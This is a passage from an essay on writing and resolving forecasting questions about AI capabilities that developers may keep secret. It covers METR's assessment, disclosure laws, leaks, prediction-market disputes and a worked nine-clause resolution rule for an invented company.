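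Even a question about METR's own opinion needs careful wording. A resolver could defend either answer to "Will METR estimate that the pace has at least doubled?", because METR's overall judgement is "around twice" and its measured figure is 1.9. "Will METR publish a central estimate of 1.5 or more?" would have resolved yes without dispute.

The best reason to accept a conclusion without seeing its evidence is that people do so all the time. Investors rely on financial auditors' opinions of accounts that investors never see, because the auditors have access and a reputation to lose. METR has both, and it also disclosed its doubts and its team's disagreements.

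METR acknowledges, however, that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its view of what might slow Anthropic down changed more than once as it received more detail. Another evaluator with the same documents might therefore have reached a different conclusion. METR made its own judgement but relied largely on data that Anthropic supplied, whereas Epoch AI ran its own test of o3. METR takes no fees, but it needs Anthropic's consent to get access again.

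Timing can bias this kind of evidence too. McCandlish says Anthropic began the process because it expected progress to keep accelerating. A company that expected an embarrassing result might never have invited an evaluator, so the lack of a similar report about another developer is not evidence of how fast that developer is progressing.

A resolver can accept METR's conclusion when the criteria name METR as a source, or when METR's whole stated range falls on one side of the threshold. In closer cases, a second evaluator who has read the unredacted evidence would help considerably by checking METR's interpretation, though not the data.

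### What the law makes developers disclose

Laws can force companies to disclose information they would prefer to keep private, but much of it goes to officials. Buck and Anders note in *How useful is the information you get*, a Redwood Research post, that California's SB 53 requires companies to report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from models they use internally.

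California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, exempts these reports from the state's public-records law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, cybersecurity or national security, but must describe the kind of material they removed and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company's published statements on that subject are somewhat more credible than its advertising. A carefully worded vague statement would probably still be legal.

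New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective January 1, 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to state officials within 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office detailed reports on their riskiest models. They have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information.

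None of these rules requires a company to tell the public how well an internal model performs. If a developer told Californian officials that such a model could break into well-defended networks, the officials would know the answer to a forecasting question about that capability, but the public evidence would still support resolving it as "no". The rules are more useful for questions about whether a document exists, because a missing framework or transparency report would visibly break the law.

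### Leaks and employees

Employees learn about new models before the public does, but the advantage is smaller than many outsiders assume. Buck, who wrote the first draft of the Redwood Research post, guesses that working inside a leading AI company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Employees he asked gave a similar figure. Buck is a well-connected researcher and hears a lot of gossip, so an ordinary forecaster would probably gain more from working at one.

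His figure is an average over many kinds of information, and the delays for individual models vary widely. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Anthropic published evaluation results for Mythos a month after it began using the model internally. A resolver who waited 2.5 months after a deadline would have learned about Mythos in time but not about o1.

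Buck and Anders expect competition to shorten such delays in the near term, since few companies can hold back their best model without falling behind rivals. But a company whose AI speeds up its own research might get far enough ahead to stop worrying about competitors. It could then keep its models internal for longer, which would leave forecasters with the least information when forecasts about AI mattered most.

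Companies restrict information internally, so employees do not know everything either. Buck thinks a technical employee knows enough to close more than half of the gap between what an outside researcher knows and what the chief executive knows, which still leaves plenty that the employee never sees. An employee's statement that the company has no such model is therefore weaker evidence than an employee's statement that they have used one.

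Their public statements can still be informative. thezvi argues that people inside the laboratories warned of rapid progress well before METR's assessment, and that outsiders should have taken them more seriously. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The insiders were right about the direction, but their warnings would hardly have settled a question with a numerical threshold. Many employees also own shares in their company, which gives them a reason to make its technology sound impressive.

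Leaks are more specific. A data leak in March 2026 revealed Mythos before Anthropic had announced it. A leaked document can establish that a model exists, particularly if the company then confirms it, but the document may be out of date or describe what the company hoped to achieve rather than what it had achieved. The absence of a leak is very weak evidence that a model doesn't exist, as the ten months of secrecy around o1 show.

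Unlike a leaked document, a whistleblower could in principle explain the evidence and answer questions. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, but not someone who tells a forecasting website that a model passed a test, so a question writer can't count on anyone coming forward.

### Prices moved by insiders

Some employees may reveal what they know by trading on it, so a sudden price movement can be worth noticing. In the two cases already described, OpenAI dismissed an employee for allegedly betting on confidential information, and four accounts profited from the launch date of GPT-5.2. Only the first case involves an identified employee.

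A price jump is weaker evidence when prices often jump for other reasons. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a company will announce a result this month. If unexplained jumps come before 40% of such announcements but occur in only 5% of months without one, a jump should raise her forecast to 77%. If instead rumours cause jumps in 20% of the months without an announcement, her forecast should rise only to 46%. AI markets are often small, so one confident amateur can move the price as much as an insider.

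An insider may also be trading on when a capability will be announced rather than on whether it exists. Between November 15 and November 20, at least two people at Anthropic knew about the Riemann proof: Alpöge and the chief executive, whom he had asked for permission to announce it. Someone in that position could have bet on whether the news would come out by a certain date. Outsiders watching the price would have learned something about the company's publicity plans, but the proof would have existed even if the company had waited until January to announce it.

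A resolver shouldn't use a market price as evidence. The price is a forecast of the resolution, so anyone with enough money could push it up and then profit from the resolution it produced. For a forecaster, the price is a reason to look for better evidence.

### Comparing the sources

| Source | Independence from the developer | Delay | Detail | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked output | Complete for correctness | One day after release for the Riemann proof | Full for the result, almost none for the process | Failures, human help, cost |
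| METR's assessment | Independent judgement, company data | One week after the work at Anthropic ended | Estimates with ranges, much evidence redacted | Whether another evaluator would agree |
| Reports required by law | Low, since the company writes them | Up to three months for internal models, and then only to officials | Public frameworks and summaries | How well an internal model performs |
| Leaks and employees' statements | Depends on the person's motive | Sometimes earlier than the company's announcement | Often a single fact | That a capability does not exist |
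| Prices moved by insiders | Depends on who is trading | Sometimes earlier than the announcement | One number | What the trader knows, or whether she knows anything |

Several sources that agree may all come from a single original source. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* and the other news articles on METR's findings describe the same assessment, which rests largely on Anthropic's data. Ten such articles are no better evidence of how fast Anthropic is progressing than one. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof also all started from one file, but each could rerun the whole test.

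## Writing a resolution rule that can be checked

A question writer can't make a developer publish its results, but she can decide in advance which evidence will count and how the question will resolve if none appears. The example here uses an invented company, Alder, and an invented test, Debug-200, in which a model has to repair 200 faults in research software. The draft question is "Will an internal model of Alder score at least 85% on Debug-200 by June 30, 2027?" Two careful resolvers could still answer it differently, and the following nine clauses are meant to prevent that.

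### Nine clauses

> Clause 1. This is a capability question. It concerns what the model could do by the deadline, whoever knew of it then.

A dispute over a bitcoin sale shows what can happen without such a clause. Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31, 2026, and disclosed the sale on June 1. Polymarket had a contract on whether Strategy would sell any by May 31. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that Polymarket told the voters settling the dispute that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify. The contract resolved no, although its rules referred to the date of the sale, not its announcement, as Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) points out. Contracts with later deadlines resolved yes on the same sale without dispute. Two traders then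 sued Polymarket for breach of contract, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

> Clause 2. The resolver accepts this evidence, in order of priority: (a) a test of the model by an outside organisation with access to it; (b) a technical document from Alder that gives the score and the test conditions; (c) a statement of the score by a named Alder executive; (d) a leaked document that Alder or two independent news organisations confirm as genuine. If two items about the same version and conditions conflict, the one listed first counts.

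A rule that names only one source fails if that source is wrong or publishes nothing. Protos describes a Polymarket contract on whether the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts. The rules named a tracking website, which showed more than $3 billion in cuts. That total relied on false claims by the department, so the resolvers had to choose between following the rules as written and going by what DOGE had actually cut.

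The condition about versions matters because two different scores can both be right, as may have been the case with o3 on FrontierMath.

> Clause 3. The threshold is 170 of the 200 problems solved, with one attempt at each and no human help. If a source reports several runs, the resolver uses their average. A vague figure counts only if every value it allows meets the threshold. Otherwise the resolver asks Alder and waits 30 days for a reply.

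Stating the threshold as a number of problems avoids disputes over rounding, since a company that solved 169 could fairly report 84.5% as 85%. The rule's last two sentences set out how to read vague announcements.

Even ordinary words in a resolution rule can cause expensive disputes. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement satisfied a contract that required "permanent" peace. Technical terms also need careful definition. Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run* (2026) specifies that a run is not autonomous if a person has to approve restarting it after a failure. That definition is useful, but the market's title gives a cost of $1 million and its resolution criteria give $10 million. A writer can avoid this mistake by stating each threshold only once.

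> Clause 4. An internal model is any model that Alder built and was using or testing by the deadline. It counts whether staff alone, selected partners or the general public can use it.

Without this clause, a release on June 20 might disqualify a model because it was no longer "internal". By contrast, Polymarket's contract on the release of Claude Mythos did not count private access. That was sensible for a question about access, but in Alder's question it would exclude most of the relevant models.

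> Clause 5. The tested version must have existed by the deadline. A test run after the deadline counts if nobody has changed the model or its software since then. If the source does not make this clear, the resolver asks for clarification.

This clause stops a resolver from using the publication date as the date of the capability. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, dates each event by the first web report that meets the market's rule. That method works for events that become public at once, but if Alder got a result in June and disclosed it in October, the method would date the result to October.

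> Clause 6. Forecasting ends on June 30, 2027. The resolver accepts evidence until June 30, 2028.

A one-year period would have been long enough to learn of o1, which OpenAI kept secret for about ten months. It may still be too short for some models, because we only know the delays for models that eventually became public.

Polymarket's rules for AI leaderboards and benchmarks handle delay in different ways. *Claude Mythos* allows seven days if the leaderboard is unavailable and then resolves to no. That is enough time for a website failure to be fixed, but it does not help if a developer keeps a result secret. *Google Gemini Parlay* required scores on two benchmarks, among other conditions, and stayed open until the outcome was confirmed. Such a contract could stay open indefinitely if nobody published a score.

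A long evidence period can also skew forecasters' records. A question can resolve yes as soon as evidence appears, but without evidence it stays open until 2028. Nearly all the questions of this kind that had resolved by the halfway point would therefore be yeses, so a platform should wait until the period ends to compute records.

> Clause 7. The test is the version of Debug-200 in use when the question opened. The resolver counts any problem missing from a reported result as failed. If the missing problems could decide the answer, the resolver asks for them.

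Suppose that the maintainers drop five faulty problems and Alder solves 172 of the remaining 195. It has met the threshold even if it would have failed all five. If it solves 168, the full score could be anything from 168 to 173, so the question remains unsettled. A rule needs such a clause because problems can turn out to be faulty after a test is in use. OpenAI, for example, dropped its OpenAI-Proof Q&A test after finding some of the problems unsolvable. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* also has a rule for the permanent loss of its leaderboard, but the replacement is described only as "another resolution source", so traders can't know which one will be used.

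> Clause 8. A yes takes effect 30 days after the evidence appears. If the publisher withdraws the evidence in that time, or corrects it so that it no longer supports a yes, the question stays open. The question's page records any later retraction, but the resolution does not change.

The waiting period would catch errors like the one that made OpenAI withdraw three mathematics manuscripts a day after publishing them, but not an error that took reviewers six months to find. Reopening the question at that point would make the resolution more accurate, but people who trade for money need to know when a payment is final. Researchers who later use the resolutions as data should use the corrected results.

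> Clause 9. The question resolves no if Alder credibly states that none of its models met the threshold by the deadline. If the evidence has not settled the question by June 30, 2028, five panelists each state a probability of yes, and the question resolves to the median.

A low score for one model is not enough for a no, because Alder may have a better one.

### What each default costs

The panel in clause 9 is one of three possible defaults. We can compare them using the earlier forecaster, who gives the capability a 60% chance and expects half of successes and a tenth of failures to become public. She therefore sees a 30% chance of evidence showing a success, a 4% chance of evidence showing a failure, and a 66% chance of no usable evidence. By her estimates, the capability exists in 45% of the cases without usable evidence (0.30/0.66).

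| Default | Her best forecast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No | 30% | 45% of the cases without evidence wrongly resolve no |
| Annulment | 88% | Two thirds of questions go unscored, and the forecast is far above her belief |
| Panel's probability | 60% if the panel says 45% | The panel's time, and forecasters must predict its judgement |

A platform can score a resolution of 45% as a weighted average of the scores for yes and no. A forecast of 60% would then get a Brier score of 0.45 × 0.16 + 0.55 × 0.36, or 0.27, compared with 0.36 if the question had resolved no. Under this rule, the forecaster does best to forecast the average resolution she expects, which is 0.30 + 0.66 × 0.45, or about 60%.

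That forecast equals her belief only if the panel interprets silence as she does. She should forecast 43% if she expects a suspicious panel to say 20%, and 76% if she expects it to say 70%. The resolver's opinion therefore still has an influence, but using a panel removes the large, systematic errors of the other two defaults.

Panels also take a lot of labor. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert forecaster resolved 100 ordinary questions with some AI help, averaging 13 minutes each. Five panelists who each spent two hours on Alder would use about 46 times as much labor as one of those questions took.

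A default of no suits a report question, because silence means that no qualifying report appeared. A panel is worth convening for a capability question if someone will use the answer and the panel is likely to have some indirect evidence. Annulment is best when the question has lost its meaning, for instance because the answer key to Debug-200 was wrong.

### Pairing the question with a report question

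A second question can separate a forecaster's belief about Alder's model from her belief about Alder's openness: "Will evidence that meets clause 2 appear by June 30, 2028, showing that an Alder model met the threshold by June 30, 2027?" It uses the same definitions but resolves to "no" unless such evidence appears.

If the same people give the capability question 60% and the report question 30%, they expect about half of successes to become public, assuming that false reports are negligible and the panel is fair. If their forecast on the report question later rises to 45% while the capability forecast stays at 60%, they have come to expect more openness rather than a more capable model.

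The deadline of the report question has to match the end of the evidence period. If it were June 30, 2027, the gap between the capability and report forecasts would reflect both secrecy and delays in reporting. A question writer who wants to separate the two can ask the report question with both deadlines. If forecasters give 20% to a report by 2027, 30% to a report by 2028 and 60% to the capability, 10 points of the 40-point gap reflect delay and 30 reflect longer secrecy.

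Manifold's question on AI-managed training runs would benefit from such a partner. It stood at 31%, and its published rationale gives two reasons it might resolve no. Companies may not trust an AI with an expensive run, or they may avoid publicizing one for fear of regulators. Readers can't tell how much each reason lowers the forecast.

Pairing is wasted effort when outsiders can buy the model and run the test, because the two forecasts will be nearly the same. It also fails when the panel has no evidence. The capability forecast then mostly predicts how the five panelists will guess, and the gap between the forecasts reflects the panelists' temperament as much as the company's secrecy. If the report forecast is higher, forecasters probably expect false reports or a sceptical panel, or have misread one of the rules.

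### Who should apply the rule

Authors often resolve their own questions because nobody else will. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten forecasts a year and grades them in the next edition. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. It gives a short reason for each verdict and acknowledges that grading requires judgement.

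State of AI Report has marked forecasts as misses when evidence was missing. In 2025 it forecast that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents, and that advertising spending on such agents would reach $5 billion. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) marks this as a miss because neither threshold "was established". That is reasonable for the first part, which required the retailer to report the figure. But State of AI Report had also marked a 2022 forecast that DeepMind would train a certain kind of large model as a miss because there was "no publicly disclosed research along these lines". DeepMind could have trained the model without disclosing it, so the grade depended on what DeepMind published, even though the forecast was about what it would train.

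The treatment is also inconsistent. A forecast that a cyberattack would trigger an emergency UN or NATO debate was graded "partial", although such a debate "was not established". The stated policy is never to edit a forecast's wording, but the scorecard notes that the 2024 edition broadened one about chip companies to "acquires or builds". That forecast was graded a hit, partly because large companies were building their own chips. Keeping the original wording and the reasons for each grade on one page at least lets readers find such problems.

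The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used a different rule when he created Manifold markets on the 2025 forecasts. The report's own grade would decide each market. If there was no grade, he would give the exact wording to Anthropic's strongest model to judge. He thought a majority of three models from different companies would be better, but preferred to keep the rule simple.

Using the report's grades prevents the market's creator from favoring himself and lets traders know whose judgement they have to predict. But it also means the markets treat missing evidence the way the report does. The rule he announced also doesn't cover partial grades, which five of the ten forecasts received. He would consult a model only if the report gave no grade, so under his rule a model can't resolve those five.

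An independent panel avoids the author's conflict of interest, but there is little evidence on how accurately panels resolve questions like Alder's. As simple precautions, panelists should have no bets on the question and no ties to Alder, and each should write down a probability before seeing the others'. Kalshi also has a committee for ambiguous cases, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

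In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 3,323 votes by UMA token holders on disputed resolutions. In 54%, the voters decided that someone had proposed an answer too early. They chose yes in 25%, no in 19% and "unknown" in 2%. Votes often correct a mistake about timing, which is much easier than judging what a secret model can do.

The voters may also have an interest in the outcome. The Defiant cites a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that at least one voter had a financial stake in the contract in about one dispute in five, and that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. Bloomberg's *Nine Crypto Whales Dominate Polymarket Disputes Worth Billions* likewise describes nine anonymous wallets as effectively controlling the most contested outcomes.

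In the dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale, voters could choose "no" based on the announcement date or "yes" based on the sale date, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026). Everyone knew the facts by then, so the vote was about what the rules meant, which Clause 1 would have settled before anyone traded.

Liu and colleagues propose letting traders appeal a vote to a trusted reviewer, who would make voters forfeit money for supporting a wrong answer. This should discourage manipulation when the reviewer can establish the truth. But if a developer withholds the result, the reviewer knows no more than the voters and can't fairly penalise anyone. Polymarket may come to rely less on these votes, because its new system can also connect to other sources, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with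 single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026).

Language models can already resolve many ordinary questions. In the January 2026 study by Bosse and colleagues, AI agents wrote 1,499 questions on subjects such as regulation, diplomacy and the weather. Three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and a fourth, based on Claude Opus 4.5, settled any disagreements.

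The expert who checked 100 of the questions by hand thought three should be annulled and found four errors in the automated resolutions. From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were unambiguous and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. The 95% intervals are wide, at 1.1% to 8.4% for questions that need annulment and 1.6% to 9.8% for wrong resolutions. The researchers put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%.

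These figures probably don't apply to questions about withheld results. None of the study's 12 topic groups was about AI capabilities, and the system kept a question only if another agent was very certain that an agent could resolve it. That filter would have removed most questions like Alder's.

All three questions that needed annulment relied on unavailable data, and the system annulled only one. Across the full set it annulled five questions, or 0.3%, and the Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues found that the hardest questions included those where a resolver must confirm that something did not happen and where news outlets might not have covered it if it had. Resolvers face this difficulty with most AI companies that do not report their capabilities.

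Kota tested three cheaper models on 1,189 resolved Kalshi questions and got 83.4% accuracy by combining their answers. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, accuracy was 97.9%, which implies about 71% on the rest. On questions about companies, accuracy stayed below 67%. Letting the models debate reduced overall accuracy to about 76%, because models switched to wrong answers that others gave confidently. Today's best models would surely do better, but they can't read a document that Alder has not published.

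*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that the best model agreed with the final UMA result in 89.6% of 259 disputed markets. This figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a model that copied UMA voters' mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them.

For Alder's question, it makes sense to let a program collect evidence, check dates and archive pages. The program could also enter a yes, subject to a person's check, when the evidence plainly meets clauses 2 to 5. If it finds nothing, it should pass the case to the panel, because failing to find a result is not evidence that there is none.

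### Five cases

The table applies the finished rule and its paired report question to five invented cases. The panel's probabilities are only examples.

| What happens | Capability question | Report question |
|---|---|---|
| Full report: on May 20, 2027, Alder publishes a score of 176 with the version and test conditions | Yes, on June 19, 2027 | Yes |
| Vague claim: on June 10, 2027, Alder says its model repairs "the great majority" of the faults, and does not answer the resolver | Panel says 65% | No |
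| Silence: no evidence appears by June 30, 2028 | Panel says 40% | No |
| Leak after the deadline: on October 12, 2027, a newspaper publishes a record of 174 repairs on June 3, and Alder confirms it | Yes, on November 11, 2027 | Yes |
| Redacted assessment: in February 2028, an evaluator with access says the best score by the deadline was "around 85%", but Alder redacts the exact figure | Panel says 55% | No |

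"The great majority" could mean 150 repairs or 190, so it doesn't meet clause 3. The panel can still consider it, and may reasonably treat Alder's failure to reply as a bad sign.

Without the extra year, the resolver would have closed the capability question on the deadline, entering a no or calling the panel three months before the leak revealed the answer. If Alder had refused to comment and no second news organization could confirm the document, the leak would have gone to the panel as weaker evidence. That caution is necessary in a real-money market because a trader could profit from a forgery.

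In the last case the resolver should ask the evaluator whether the model solved at least 170 problems. Alder might allow a one-word answer even if it wants to keep the exact score from competitors. A confirmation would change both resolutions to yes. Otherwise, Alder could let the panelists read the full assessment in confidence, though the public would then have to trust them as well as the evaluator.

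### Are nine clauses too many?

Many people will not read a nine-clause rule before making a forecast, and those who do may spend more effort on its wording than on thinking about AI. A rule this detailed can also settle a different question from the one people care about. Someone who wonders whether AI can repair research software may not care whether it solved 170 problems or 169, or whether it needed a second attempt.

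Some evidence suggests that clearer wording prevents few disputes. Wen and colleagues gave language models the rules of disputed and undisputed Polymarket events. The best model told them apart only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes seem to come mainly from incomplete evidence, conflicting reports and late confirmation.

But most of Alder's clauses address those problems. Clauses 2, 5 and 6 say what to do when reports conflict or arrive late, and clause 9 covers evidence that never arrives. The experiment shows that these models could not predict disputes from the text, but it does not show that a better rule would have failed to settle them. In Strategy's case, one sentence on the date of confirmation could have prevented a dispute over a contract with more than $60 million in trading.

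The complaint about drift is fair for clause 3, which narrows the question to a particular kind of score. Most of the other clauses keep the question closer to what a reader would have had in mind, because they stop the answer from depending on a press release, a product launch or a change to the test.

A platform can reduce the burden by using the same clauses for every question of this kind and showing forecasters a two-sentence summary first. Writers can also drop clauses that are unlikely to matter. For example, the year of waiting and the panel are unnecessary if outsiders can run the test on a model already on sale. For a secret model, even a short rule should specify whether the question is about the capability or a report of it, when the resolver stops accepting evidence, and how the question resolves if there is none.
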